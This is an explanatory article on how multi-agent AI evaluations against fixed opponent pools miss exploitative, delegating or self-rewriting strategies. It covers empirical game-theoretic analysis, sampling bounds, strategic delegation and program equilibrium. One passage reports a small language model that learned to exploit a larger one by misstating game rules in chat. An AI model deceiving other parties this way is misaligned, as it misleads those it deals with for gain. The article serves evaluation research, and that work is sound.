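# Testing AI agents against fixed opponents when they can delegate, copy or rewrite themselves

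## What does a test against a fixed pool of opponents measure?

A multi-agent evaluation tests how well an AI agent does when the outcome also depends on what other agents do, as in a card game, a negotiation or an auction. Usually, an evaluator writes the rules, chooses some opponents, has the agent play each of them many times, and reports an average score or a rating. Anyone who relies on that number assumes that the agent will later meet similar opponents under similar rules.

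Both assumptions are less secure for agents built on large language models, because these agents can write code and start other agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, treats this as a feature of ordinary deployments, in which agents can request, authorise or spawn other agents to act for them where a company's system allows it. An agent that can appoint a sub-agent, bind itself to a course of action, copy itself or rewrite its own code has options that the evaluator may not have included in the test.

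*MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni, Kempinski and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and a fixed pool of opponents built from its entries. In the competition, 76 teams entered 944 agents, which played four text games: Colonel Blotto, where two players secretly divide troops among battlefields; a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma repeated over several rounds; the word game Codenames; and Secret Mafia, a game of hidden roles. The organisers then froze some of the top entries as reference agents, three for the first three games and four for Secret Mafia, so that anyone can test a new agent offline. The new agent plays 198 games against them on a schedule that rotates seats and roles. These games change the new agent's rating but not the reference agents' ratings.

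Every run of this schedule uses the same seating, roles and match order, so results can be compared between laboratories. The margin of error on a win rate ranges from about 10 percentage points in Secret Mafia to 18 in Colonel Blotto. More games would shrink this margin but would not add opponents. The organisers want the Secret Mafia rating read as a local estimate against the pool. They had seen how ratings depend on the available opponents during the open stage of the competition, when agents could inflate their ratings by repeatedly beating weak house players that were always in the queue.

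### The terms, on one Prisoner's Dilemma

A game consists of players, strategies and payoffs. A strategy is a complete rule for how a player behaves, so "cooperate until the other side defects, then defect forever" counts as one strategy. A player may also randomise among strategies, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. A payoff is the number a player receives once all the strategies have run their course. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that *MINDGAMES* uses, each pair of players earns the following in each round, with the row player's payoff first:

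| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) defines the standard concepts in terms of the best response, the strategy that earns a player the most against given strategies of the others. In a single round, defection is the best response whatever the other player does, because it earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single round.

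Regret measures how far a player is from that condition. If u(s, t) is the payoff to strategy s against strategy t, the player's regret is

max over s′ of u(s′, t) − u(s, t),

the most it could gain by switching while the other player stands still. At mutual cooperation each player's regret is 5 − 3 = 2, and at mutual defection it is 0. The maximum always runs over a stated set of alternatives, here the two moves in the table. A larger set can raise regret but never lower it.

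The safety value is the payoff a player can guarantee whatever the others do. Here it is 1 per round, and defection secures it.

Repetition lets strategies react to each other. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, constant defection earns 5 + 9 = 14 points and constant cooperation earns 30. The best response is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, which earns 32. Against a constant defector, the best response is to defect every round. Whether a strategy is good in the repeated game therefore depends on its opponents, and a fixed pool tests it only against the opponents in that pool.

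Exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent can gain against a strategy. It is easiest to interpret in a zero-sum game such as chess or Rock, Paper, Scissors, where the agent loses whatever the opponent gains. The Prisoner's Dilemma is general-sum, meaning the players' total payoff varies with the outcome, from 2 to 6 points a round. An opponent's best response may therefore leave the agent with a high score or with nothing. Tit-for-tat gets 27 points against its best response, which defects only in the last round, while an unconditional cooperator gets 0 because the best response to it is to defect every round.

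The evaluator's scoring rule can also change the game. *MINDGAMES* adds up each agent's points over the match, then gives +1 to whoever has the highest total and −1 to everyone else. Under that rule, three agents that always defect tie for first and get +1 each, as do three that always cooperate. An agent trained on that reward has no reason to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, although the game gives three times as many points for cooperation.

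### The average, the worst case and the absent opponent

Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed two numbers for an agent that faces a pool. Population return is its average payoff against an opponent drawn at random. Within-population exploitability is the damage that the most effective member of the pool does to it, a cheap substitute for a search over all possible opponents. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, write them for an agent π and a pool P as

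population return = average of u(π, π′) over all π′ in P,

within-population exploitability = −min of u(π, π′) over all π′ in P.

The two papers recommend looking at both numbers, since an agent can beat most of a pool and still lose heavily to one member. Both papers study zero-sum games. In a general-sum game, the opponent that earns the most may not be the one that harms the agent most, so for the Prisoner's Dilemma the useful second number is the agent's own worst result in the pool.

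Even the two together can miss a serious weakness. Suppose a language-model agent plays tit-for-tat, except that whenever its opponent apologises in the chat before a round, it cooperates in that round. Its pool consists of three programs that never use the chat, and each match lasts ten rounds.

| Opponent | In the pool? | Agent's points | Opponent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | yes | 30 | 30 |
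| Cooperates until the first defection, then always defects | yes | 30 | 30 |
| Always defects, silently | yes | 9 | 14 |
| Always defects, apologises before each round | no | 0 | 50 |

The forgiving agent's population return is 23, and its worst result is 9, one point below the 10 that constant defection guarantees. A constant defector in the same pool averages 12.7. The forgiving agent therefore looks far better for almost no additional risk, but the apologising defector exploits it completely. The ranking also depends on who is in the pool. If two unconditional cooperators replace the first two programs, the constant defector averages 36.7 while the forgiving agent stays at 23.

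Lanctot and colleagues compared how badly a program loses to the best opponent in a fixed pool with how badly it loses to an opponent trained to beat it. They used 43 programs from old Rock, Paper, Scissors tournaments, in matches of 1,000 throws. The most effective pool member beat a given program by 316.1 points on average. They then trained eight versions of two reinforcement-learning algorithms, which improve by trial and error, against each program. The best of the eight won by 420.3 points on average. Other learners might have won by more, so the higher figure is still a lower bound on exploitability. A learner's own score also depended on which programs it had trained against. It averaged about 220 points a match when it trained against all of them, but only 120 to 130 against programs held out of its training.

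In more complicated games, an agent can win a competition and still lose heavily to an opponent trained specifically to beat it. ByteRL won the 2022 competition in Legends of Code and Magic, a card game designed for AI research. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, repeated a published attack that trains a new player against a frozen copy of ByteRL, and the attacker eventually won about 90% of its games. Rubin then attacked two versions of an agent that searches ahead during play. Those attackers' win rates levelled off at about 62% and 69%, although the search agents had won only 50.5% and 56.6% of their games against ByteRL. Agents with similar results in direct matches therefore differed by up to 28 percentage points in how often a trained attacker beat them. The comparison is somewhat loose because the search agents knew the opponent's deck list in the attack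 runs but had to guess it in the direct matches.

A pool of strong opponents would not solve the problem, although *MINDGAMES* does select its references partly by rank. The best evidence comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The adversaries did not play Go well, so an evaluator who picked opponents by general strength would have left them out. They won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, a trick that human experts could learn.

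Language models show the same weakness in general-sum games. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, in a coin-splitting game. After roughly 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one, sometimes by misstating the rules in the chat, as when it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the larger share. Against a frozen model that the researchers had trained to reciprocate, a new learner settled on cooperation instead. An agent should therefore be judged by the payoff it gets against a best-responding opponent, not by whether such an opponent exists. A fixed pool reveals that payoff only if some member happens to behave like that opponent.

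The same bias can enter during development. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* that selecting agents against static opponents risks fitting them to those opponents' flaws. For example, one *MINDGAMES* team reported that its fine-tuned agents overfitted to specific troop allocations in Colonel Blotto and ended up always defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

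### The base game and the choice of who plays it

All these opponents play the base game, which is the interaction as the evaluator wrote it down. Somebody also chose which agents to send. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) models the two decisions separately. The deployed models play a base game, while the parties that deploy them play a selection game in which each move is a choice of model from a portfolio. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) represents the choice as a payoff table. Two human principals, the people the agents act for, each pick an AI delegate. The table lists the predicted results for every pairing, and a solver uses it to compute the Nash equilibria of the choice.

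Such a game is a meta-game, in which the strategies are whole agents, policies or choices about agents, and the payoffs are the results of their matches. A test against a fixed pool fills in one row of the payoff table, which holds the new agent's results against the opponents the evaluator chose.

The extra layer does not always change the prediction. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) studies populations that take guidance from language models, and proves for a one-shot setting that the equilibria of the meta-game produce exactly the mixed Nash equilibria of the base game. In that setting, an evaluator who analysed only the base game would reach the same prediction. The prediction can change when a choice about the agent achieves something that no move in the base game can.

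Such choices are meta-strategies. A player can commit by delegating to an agent whose later behaviour is fixed in a way the other side can verify. It can create more agents to take several seats or cast several votes. It can also rewrite itself or a sub-agent, during a match or between matches. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents might condition their play on each other's source code, which would allow commitments unavailable to humans, and that people might reprogram their agents' preferences.

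### Missing opponents and inexpressible strategies

An opponent is missing if the rules of the test allow it but nobody put it in the pool. The apologising defector is missing, and so were the attackers that beat ByteRL and KataGo. A strategy is inexpressible if the test's interface gives no player a way to carry it out.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma in *MINDGAMES*, the environment accepts only "cooperate" or "defect" for each opponent in each decision turn, and it replaces any invalid action with "cooperate". An agent can promise in the chat to cooperate only if the other agent's code does the same, but the environment does not show it that code or enforce the promise. An agent that starts a copy of itself does not gain an extra player in the game. The reference agents are frozen, so they cannot rewrite themselves in response to an agent that does.

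A player that uses several agents internally still acts through the same interface. The team Phoebus came first in the unlimited division of Secret Mafia with a system in which one module analyses the state of the game and another writes the public move. To the other players, this system is one participant with one rule for turning observations into actions. Dividing the work may well improve its play, but it adds no strategy that the base game lacked. Delegation adds a new strategic option when, for example, the other players can see the delegate's instructions and rely on them.

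Evaluators can search for missing opponents. Rubin's attack needed a frozen target, the ordinary rules and computing time, and every stronger attacker raises the lower bound on exploitability. However long it runs, the same search cannot find a strategy that the permitted moves can't express, because it only tries rules for choosing among those moves. Measured regret is also limited to the permitted moves. Mutual defection in a single round has zero regret relative to the two moves in the payoff table. If players could bind themselves to cooperate exactly when the other is bound in the same way, mutual cooperation at 3 points each could also be stable, but evaluators could not learn this from matches without that option.

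Strategies that the simulator cannot express are therefore the harder problem. Wellman and colleagues note that a game model built from simulated matches typically covers only some of the strategies its simulator allows, and that further simulation can add more of them. But the simulator doesn't allow a player to make a binding promise or take an additional seat, so more simulation can't add those moves. To test them, the evaluator has to write a different game and decide in advance which new moves to allow, who can observe them and what a player gives up to make them.

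## What can be concluded from a game built out of simulated matches?

An evaluator with a simulator can fill in the whole payoff table, instead of one row, by choosing some strategies and running matches between every combination of them. The evaluator then treats the table of average results as a game. An equilibrium of that game predicts which behaviour would last if every player were free to switch, which an average score against a pool cannot do. The name of this method, empirical game-theoretic analysis (EGTA), goes back to Wellman's *Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2006).

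A simulator is a program that plays out a match between any strategies the analyst supplies. The analyst picks a few strategies for each player, and the base game with only those strategies allowed is the restricted game. The simulator runs each profile, meaning each combination of one strategy per player, many times. The average payoffs form the empirical game, and a standard algorithm finds its Nash equilibria. The analyst then tests other strategies against each equilibrium to see whether a player could profit by switching, adds any that succeed to the restricted game, and repeats the analysis.

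Researchers developed the method to study markets that were too complicated to solve on paper. In a 2001 doctoral thesis, William Walsh estimated payoffs for bidding strategies in a simulated supply chain. A year later, he and several IBM researchers studied pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three heuristic strategies, or hand-written rules of thumb. Wellman and colleagues credit Walsh and the IBM researchers as the first to argue openly for equilibrium analysis of games estimated by simulation.

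Much of the later research used the Trading Agent Competition, a series of contests between programs that trade in simulated markets. Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman pointed out in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game* (2007) that a tournament's results come from one particular path through the possible combinations of strategies, so a tournament has the same weakness as a fixed pool. They simulated further matches between agents from the 2005 tournament and found interactions that the tournament had not shown. For the 2006 agents, they computed a candidate equilibrium and used it as the background population when comparing the agents, so that the mix of opponents depended on the analysis rather than on which agents had happened to meet.

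Researchers now build such tables from matches between language models. *Game of Phones* (2026) estimates payoffs for simulated scam calls between a scammer and a "baiter" who tries to counter the scam, and uses the equilibrium as a benchmark for the models' choice of tactics. In *CoopEval* (2026), each player picks a language model to play a social dilemma for it, so the strategies are whole models. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) applies the method to pricing agents. Rating methods such as Nash averaging and α-Rank also start from such a table.

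### An auction with three bidders

Wellman and colleagues work through a small example in which three bidders compete for three goods, sold one after another. The highest bidder wins each good and pays its own bid. Each bidder works out how much the next good would add to the value of what it has already won, and bids a fixed fraction of that amount, its shading factor. A lower factor means a larger profit on each good won but a smaller chance of winning it. The restricted game allows three factors, and 10,000 simulations of each distinct profile gave these average payoffs to a bidder:

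| Bidder's own factor | Others: 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | 51.5 | 44.7 | 39.8 | 36.9 | 32.0 | 28.0 |
| **0.5** | 44.2 | 40.9 | 37.6 | 36.8 | 33.3 | 29.9 |
| **0.7** | 28.9 | 27.0 | 25.6 | 25.6 | 23.9 | 22.0 |

If all three bidders use 0.3, each earns 51.5. A bidder who switches alone earns 44.2 with 0.5 or 28.9 with 0.7, so nobody gains by switching. This is the only pure equilibrium (one in which no bidder randomises), because a bidder earns less with 0.7 than with 0.5 in every column, and once all bidders have dropped 0.7, a bidder earns less with 0.5 than with 0.3 in every remaining column.

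But one of those comparisons is very close. When all three bidders use 0.5, each earns 36.8, and a bidder who switches to 0.3 earns 36.9. So the claim that there is only one pure equilibrium depends on a difference of 0.1 between two estimated averages.

The table also doesn't show whether a bidder would do better with a factor that the analysts left out. To test 0.4 against the equilibrium, they need to simulate only one more profile, with one bidder at 0.4 and two at 0.3. The bidder at 0.4 earns 50.48, less than the 51.5 it would earn at 0.3, so the equilibrium holds. The margin is only about 1.0, though, compared with 7.3 for a deviation to 0.5. An analyst who skipped the simulation and averaged the entries for 0.3 and 0.5 would have predicted 47.85 for the deviator. That prediction correctly favours 0.3, but its error is more than twice the true margin.

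This check shows only whether a factor of 0.4 breaks the old equilibrium. All three bidders using 0.4 might be a new equilibrium, but the analysts would have to simulate more of the nine other profiles that include 0.4 to find out. They also haven't tested a factor of 0.2 or a bidder that plans ahead for the later goods.

### The cost of filling the table

With n players and |S| strategies each, a complete table has |S|ⁿ profiles. If the players are interchangeable, only the number of players using each strategy matters, and the count falls to

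C(n + |S| − 1, n),

the number of ways to distribute n players among |S| strategies. For the auction, this reduces 27 profiles to 10.

Symmetry reduces the number of profiles to simulate, but larger games still have too many. In *Approximate strategic reasoning through hierarchical reduction of large symmetric games*, Wellman, Reeves and colleagues (2005) compared 35 strategies for an eight-player travel-shopping game in the Trading Agent Competition. A reliable estimate for one profile took about two hours of simulation. The full table would have taken 4.5 trillion hours, and the 118 million profiles that are distinct under symmetry would still have taken 236 million hours. They therefore approximated the game with a four-player version in which each player chooses a strategy for two seats, which leaves 73,815 profiles.

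One test of this shortcut used a one-item auction with a known solution. With four bidders, each bids 3/4 of its value in equilibrium. The reduced version of that auction gives 2/3, while an ordinary two-bidder auction gives 1/2. The paper notes that in other games, an equilibrium of the reduced game may be arbitrarily far from an equilibrium of the full one.

Checking one proposed equilibrium takes far less simulation than finding them all. If all eight players use the same strategy, the analyst has to simulate that profile and 34 deviations from it, which takes about 70 hours at the same rate. But adding a thirty-sixth strategy to the complete table would mean simulating another 27 million profiles. An agent that can write its own sub-agents may well produce new strategies faster than an evaluator can simulate them.

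### How many matches are enough?

Estimated payoffs contain sampling error, and small errors can create or remove equilibria. Wellman and colleagues generated 100 random auction games and looked for approximate pure equilibria after 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 samples per profile. At 100 samples, many of the equilibria they found were not equilibria under the true payoffs, but more samples steadily eliminated these spurious ones.

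The usual remedy is to allow for a small gain from switching. An ε-equilibrium is a profile from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. Suppose that every entry in the table is within ε of its true value, the average over an endless number of matches. At a true equilibrium, no deviation pays. In the empirical game, the payoff from staying may look up to ε too low and the payoff from deviating up to ε too high, so a deviation may appear to gain up to 2ε. The same argument works in the other direction. If a deviation appears to gain at most 2ε, its true gain is at most 4ε. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, prove both steps together:

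true equilibria ⊆ 2ε-equilibria of the empirical game ⊆ 4ε-equilibria under the true payoffs.

An analyst who reports every 2ε-equilibrium of the empirical game therefore includes every true equilibrium of the restricted game, and every profile on the list is a 4ε-equilibrium of that game. Reporting only the exact equilibria of the empirical game gives a shorter list but may omit a true equilibrium.

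To find out how many matches this takes, analysts often use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent, bounded samples is likely to stray from its true mean. Let c be the width of the payoff range, K the number of payoffs to estimate and δ the accepted chance that any of them is off by more than ε. Then the number of samples per profile, m, must satisfy

m ≥ c² ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²).

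A game with two players and three strategies each has nine profiles and two payoffs per profile, so K = 18. With c = 1 and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives ln(720)/0.005, or 1,316 matches per profile and about 11,800 in all. Halving ε quadruples both match counts. With ε still at 0.05, doubling the strategies to six per player raises the matches per profile only to 1,594, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of K, but the number of profiles rises to 36, which brings the total to more than 57,000.

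The three-bidder auction also has 18 separate payoffs, so the formula can be used to check whether its difference of 0.1 is larger than the possible error. The averages in the table run from 22.0 to 51.5, so single payoffs must span at least 29.5. At 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, the error bound is then at least about 0.5, which is larger than the difference. The bound therefore cannot rule out a second equilibrium in which all three bidders use 0.5, and a careful analyst would report it as a candidate.

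*A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) applies such bounds to real data. One example uses three versions of the Go program AlphaGo, with between 63 and 133 games for each pairing, and finds an equilibrium in which every player uses the same version. The bound gives only 78% confidence that switching to another of the three would not raise a player's win rate by more than 30 percentage points. Another example is a three-by-three table from a simplified poker game, with payoffs from −13 to 13 and 100 samples per profile. Keeping the error to at most 0.05 with 95% confidence would have required 886,000 samples per profile. That target is strict, at 0.2% of the payoff range, but an evaluator who pays for every language-model call could hardly afford that many samples.

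Hoeffding's inequality often gives looser bounds than necessary, because it allows for the largest variance possible within the payoff range. *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (Cousins, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) uses bounds that also account for the actual variance and need fewer samples when payoffs vary little. Analysts can also run fewer matches if they stop sampling a profile once it is very unlikely to be an equilibrium.

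Another option is to estimate the uncertainty from the recorded matches. Wellman and colleagues built a payoff table for a two-bidder auction from 20 samples per profile. Even a variance-based bound guaranteed only that each payoff was within about 5.6 of the truth. They then used the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws samples at random from the recorded ones, rebuilds the table and recalculates how much a player could gain by deviating from the equilibrium. In 95% of the redraws, the gain was at most about 0.72. The true gain, which they could calculate exactly in this small game, was 0.01. The bootstrap comes with no guarantee, however, and Areyan Viqueira and colleagues warn that it can be too optimistic when the data are skewed or contain outliers. An agent that fails rarely but badly would produce such data.

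All these calculations assume that each sample is an independent draw from the same simulator. This allows payoffs within a match to depend on each other, but the assumption fails if an agent changes between matches, because early and late matches then measure different strategies.

### Strategies outside the table

A sampling guarantee relates the empirical game to the restricted game, so it covers only profiles of strategies in the table and deviations to other strategies in the table. Even with unlimited matches, an analyst would learn the restricted game exactly but nothing about how a missing strategy performs. Wellman and colleagues acknowledge that strong theoretical links between the solutions of restricted and base games are generally lacking, so confidence in inferring one from the other rests on experiments.

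Precision and recall, two measures from information retrieval, can describe the errors in such an analysis. Precision is the share of the equilibria found that are real, and recall is the share of the real equilibria that were found. Wellman and colleagues use them for errors caused by sampling, but they apply equally to errors caused by missing strategies. A missing strategy lowers precision if it would break an equilibrium in the table, and lowers recall if an equilibrium of the base game needs it.

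Both errors can occur even with exact payoffs. For example, a table for the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma might contain only two strategies, tit-for-tat and a variant that always defects in the tenth round.

| | Other plays tit-for-tat | Other defects in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 27 |
| **Defects in the last round** | 32 | 28 |

Defecting in the last round is better against either opponent, so the only equilibrium has both players cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting in the last, earning 28 points each. This equilibrium is spurious because the table leaves out the strategy of defecting in the last two rounds, which would earn 30 points against an opponent who defects only in the last.

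In fact, every equilibrium of this ten-round game leads to constant defection. In the last round where a player might cooperate, that player can gain at least one point by defecting then and in every later round. This loses nothing afterwards, because both players were going to defect in those later rounds anyway. Neither strategy in the table can produce constant defection, so precision and recall are both zero, even though there is no sampling error.

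Tuyls and colleagues, for example, used real matches to compare two versions of AlphaGo, one that used only a value network, which judges positions, and one that used only a policy network, which proposes moves. The value version dominated the policy version, so it is the equilibrium in a table of just these two. They then added Zen, an older commercial program, which beat the value version and lost to the policy version. The three programs beat each other in a cycle, as in Rock, Paper, Scissors, and the equilibrium becomes a mixture of them. The full version of AlphaGo dominates all three, so adding it to the table makes it the equilibrium by itself. More games between the first two programs would not have revealed either change.

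A larger table is not always a better guide, either. Wellman and colleagues give a two-player game with four strategies, in which the payoffs to the row player are:

| | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 | Other plays 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **2** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **3** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **4** | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

If the table contains only strategy 1, both players use it in equilibrium, and a player who could switch to strategy 4 would gain 3. With strategies 1 and 2 in the table, both players use 2 and the possible gain rises to 4. With the first three, both use 3 and the gain is 5. The gain drops to zero only when strategy 4 enters the table. An evaluator who expanded the table from one strategy to three would find a new equilibrium each time, each less stable in the full game than the one before.

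Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, propose judging a set of strategies by a different profile, the one with the least regret when players may deviate to any strategy in the full game. Adding strategies can never make this measure worse. In the example, it stays at 3 for each player until strategy 4 is added, because until then the profile in which both players use strategy 1 has the least regret. Computing the measure requires a best response over the full game, which the evaluator usually lacks. Some researchers instead pool all the strategies their methods have generated and count only deviations within that pool. Wang, Ma and Wellman found that profiles with high regret in the full game could then look nearly stable.

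Adding strategies still helps, because it may show that a player could gain by switching from its equilibrium strategy to a new one. If the estimate of that gain is sound, adding more strategies cannot restore the equilibrium. Failing to find a profitable strategy is weaker evidence for the equilibrium, since one not yet tried may succeed. Methods that generate strategies automatically, such as policy-space response oracles (PSRO), repeat this search many times.

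Even a perfect search for profitable deviations can miss equilibria that depend on a strategy missing from the table. Suppose the table for a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma contains only defection, and the evaluator then lets players commit to cooperating only with a player who has made the same commitment. If only one player commits, that player faces an ordinary defector, defects too and earns 1 point, as before. The search finds no gain and stops, missing the equilibrium in which both players commit and cooperate. To find it, the evaluator has to add the commitment to the table for both players and run the match in which both use it.

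## How do delegation and commitment change the predicted outcome?

A player can sometimes gain by giving up an option, as long as the other players know it is gone. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point about bargaining in the 1950s. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) uses a game in which a proposer offers a responder either $1 or $5 out of $6, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. The responder does better to accept $1 than to refuse it, so the proposer offers $1 and keeps $5. Suppose instead the responder first hires an agent, pays the agent only for refusing $1 or accepting $5, and shows the proposer the contract. The proposer then has to offer $5 to get anything. The responder gains $4, minus the cost of the agent, by giving up the ability to accept $1.

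The bargaining game has the same moves and payoffs with or without the agent. An evaluator who looked only at how players make and answer offers would predict an offer of $1, but the responder could make that prediction wrong by delegating to the agent before the first offer.

### Two firms that can hire managers

In the 1980s, economists applied this idea to competing firms and called it strategic delegation. Vickers published an early model in 1985. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, and Sklivas (1987) then studied markets in which each owner (the principal) sets the pay of a manager (the delegate) before the managers compete. Although the owners care only about profit, they do not pay their managers simply to maximise it.

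Suppose that two firms sell the same product, have no costs and choose their outputs at the same time. If they produce q₁ and q₂, each unit sells for 12 − q₁ − q₂, and firm 1 earns

q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂).

For a given q₂, this profit is highest when q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2, which is firm 1's best response. Firm 2's best response has the same form. Both equations hold only when each firm produces 4, so the price is 4 and each firm earns 16.

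Now the owner of firm 1 hires a manager and ties the manager's pay to profit plus a bonus of b for every unit produced. The bonus need not make the manager more expensive, because the owner can lower the fixed salary to compensate. The manager's best response is (12 + b − q₂)/2. Firm 2 knows about the bonus and still maximises profit, so the outputs become

q₁ = 4 + 2b/3 and q₂ = 4 − b/3,

and the price is 4 − b/3. The owner of firm 1 earns

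(4 + 2b/3)(4 − b/3) = 16 + 4b/3 − 2b²/9,

which is highest at b = 3. The firms then produce 6 and 3, the price is 3, and their profits are 18 and 9.

The owner of firm 2 can do the same. If the two bonuses are b₁ and b₂, firm 1 produces 4 + (2b₁ − b₂)/3 and the price is 4 − (b₁ + b₂)/3. Maximising each firm's profit over its own bonus gives b₁ = 3 − b₂/4 and b₂ = 3 − b₁/4, so both bonuses are 2.4. Each firm produces 4.8, the price falls to 2.4, and each owner earns 11.52.

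These profits agree with Fershtman and Judd's general formulas. If the price is a − bQ, where Q is total output and b is now the slope of demand, and each unit costs c to produce, each firm earns (a − c)²/9b without delegation and 2(a − c)²/25b with it. In their model, managers receive a bonus on sales revenue, which makes them give less weight to production costs. This example has no production costs, so a bonus on revenue would change nothing, and it uses a bonus on output instead.

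The owners' choice is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma. If each can pay either no bonus or a bonus of 2.4, an owner earns:

| | Other owner pays no bonus | Other owner pays 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Pays no bonus** | 16 | 10.24 |
| **Pays 2.4** | 17.92 | 11.52 |

Paying the bonus is better in both columns, although both owners would be better off if neither paid it.

An evaluator who tested only output choices would predict that each firm earns 16, and the usual check for profitable deviations would support that prediction. If firm 1 produces 6 while firm 2 keeps producing 4, firm 1 earns only 12. But if a manager with a visible bonus produces the 6 for firm 1, firm 2 cuts its output to 3 and firm 1 earns 18. The check misses this gain because it holds firm 2's output fixed, and running more matches or adding more output levels would not change that. Either owner could gain by being the first to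 appoint an aggressive manager, so neither would leave the outcome at 16 each.

The error can also go the other way, since Fershtman and Judd, like Sklivas, find that delegation makes firms less competitive when they set prices instead of quantities. Suppose that a firm charging p sells 12 − 2p + p′ units when its rival charges p′, again with no costs. Without delegation, both firms charge 4 and earn 32. If each owner can charge its manager a fee per unit sold, both choose a fee of about 0.55, prices rise to about 4.36, and each owner earns about 33.3. Delegation has opposite effects in the two settings because a firm has reason to raise its price when its rival does, but to cut its output when its rival produces more. An evaluator therefore can't correct a prediction that ignores managers by always adjusting it in the same direction.

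The prediction also depends on which contracts the owners can write. If one owner can bind a manager to produce exactly 4, that manager will not react to the other firm's bonus, so the other owner does best by producing 4 too. Producing 4 each is then an equilibrium again, but producing 4.8 each is still one as well, because an owner who faces a manager with a bonus of 2.4 cannot earn more than 11.52 with either kind of contract. Fershtman and Judd argue that owners who are unsure about demand will avoid fixed outputs, because they want their managers to adapt to conditions. They also show that the distortion of managers' incentives disappears as the number of firms grows, so it matters most in games with few players.

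Laboratory evidence for the theory is mixed. In *Strategic delegation in experimental markets* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 2004), owners in a quantity-setting duopoly chose between paying managers for profit alone and adding a sales bonus. The theory predicts that owners will choose the bonus, but they rarely did. An owner gains from the bonus only if the rival's manager responds by cutting output, so withholding it is reasonable when that response is unlikely. *Delegation with complements and substitutes* (Potters and Yang, 2019) cites a 2016 experiment with results more favourable to the theory. Owners in that experiment made their managers more aggressive by paying them less when competitors earned more.

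### A program that reads the other program

In the duopoly, each manager's bonus stays the same whatever the other owner does. A conditional commitment depends on the other side's behaviour or commitments, as when a shop promises to match any competitor's price. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, also trace this idea to Schelling, who wrote in 1956 that a player "must commit himself to a conditional choice".

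Conditional commitments are difficult when players move simultaneously, because neither has yet made the choice on which the other's depends. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, avoids this problem by having each player submit a computer program that can read the other's text. For a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, Tennenholtz proposed a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

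With this matching program added, the Prisoner's Dilemma has the following payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other submits matching program |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **Defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Submits matching program** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If both players submit the matching program, both cooperate and earn 3. If one player switches to a different program, the other player's program no longer finds a copy of itself and defects. The player who switched then earns 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating unconditionally, so it is an equilibrium for both to submit the matching program.

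Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because a player gains nothing by being the only one to submit the matching program, but it is fragile. The matching program does as well as defection against both simple strategies and better against a copy of itself, so a player who sees any chance of meeting a copy should submit it. Mutual cooperation therefore becomes a second predicted outcome when the program is available, which it could not be if players had only unconditional moves.

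Tennenholtz extends the construction to any finite game with any number of players. Everyone submits the same program, which contains an agreed strategy for each player and a punishment for each possible deviator. Each program compares the submitted texts before acting. If they are all identical, it plays its owner's agreed strategy. If one player's text differs, the other players' programs play the strategies that hold that player's payoff as low as possible. This can support any payoffs the players could produce by choosing their strategies independently, provided nobody gets less than they would under the punishment.

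### The commitment folk theorem

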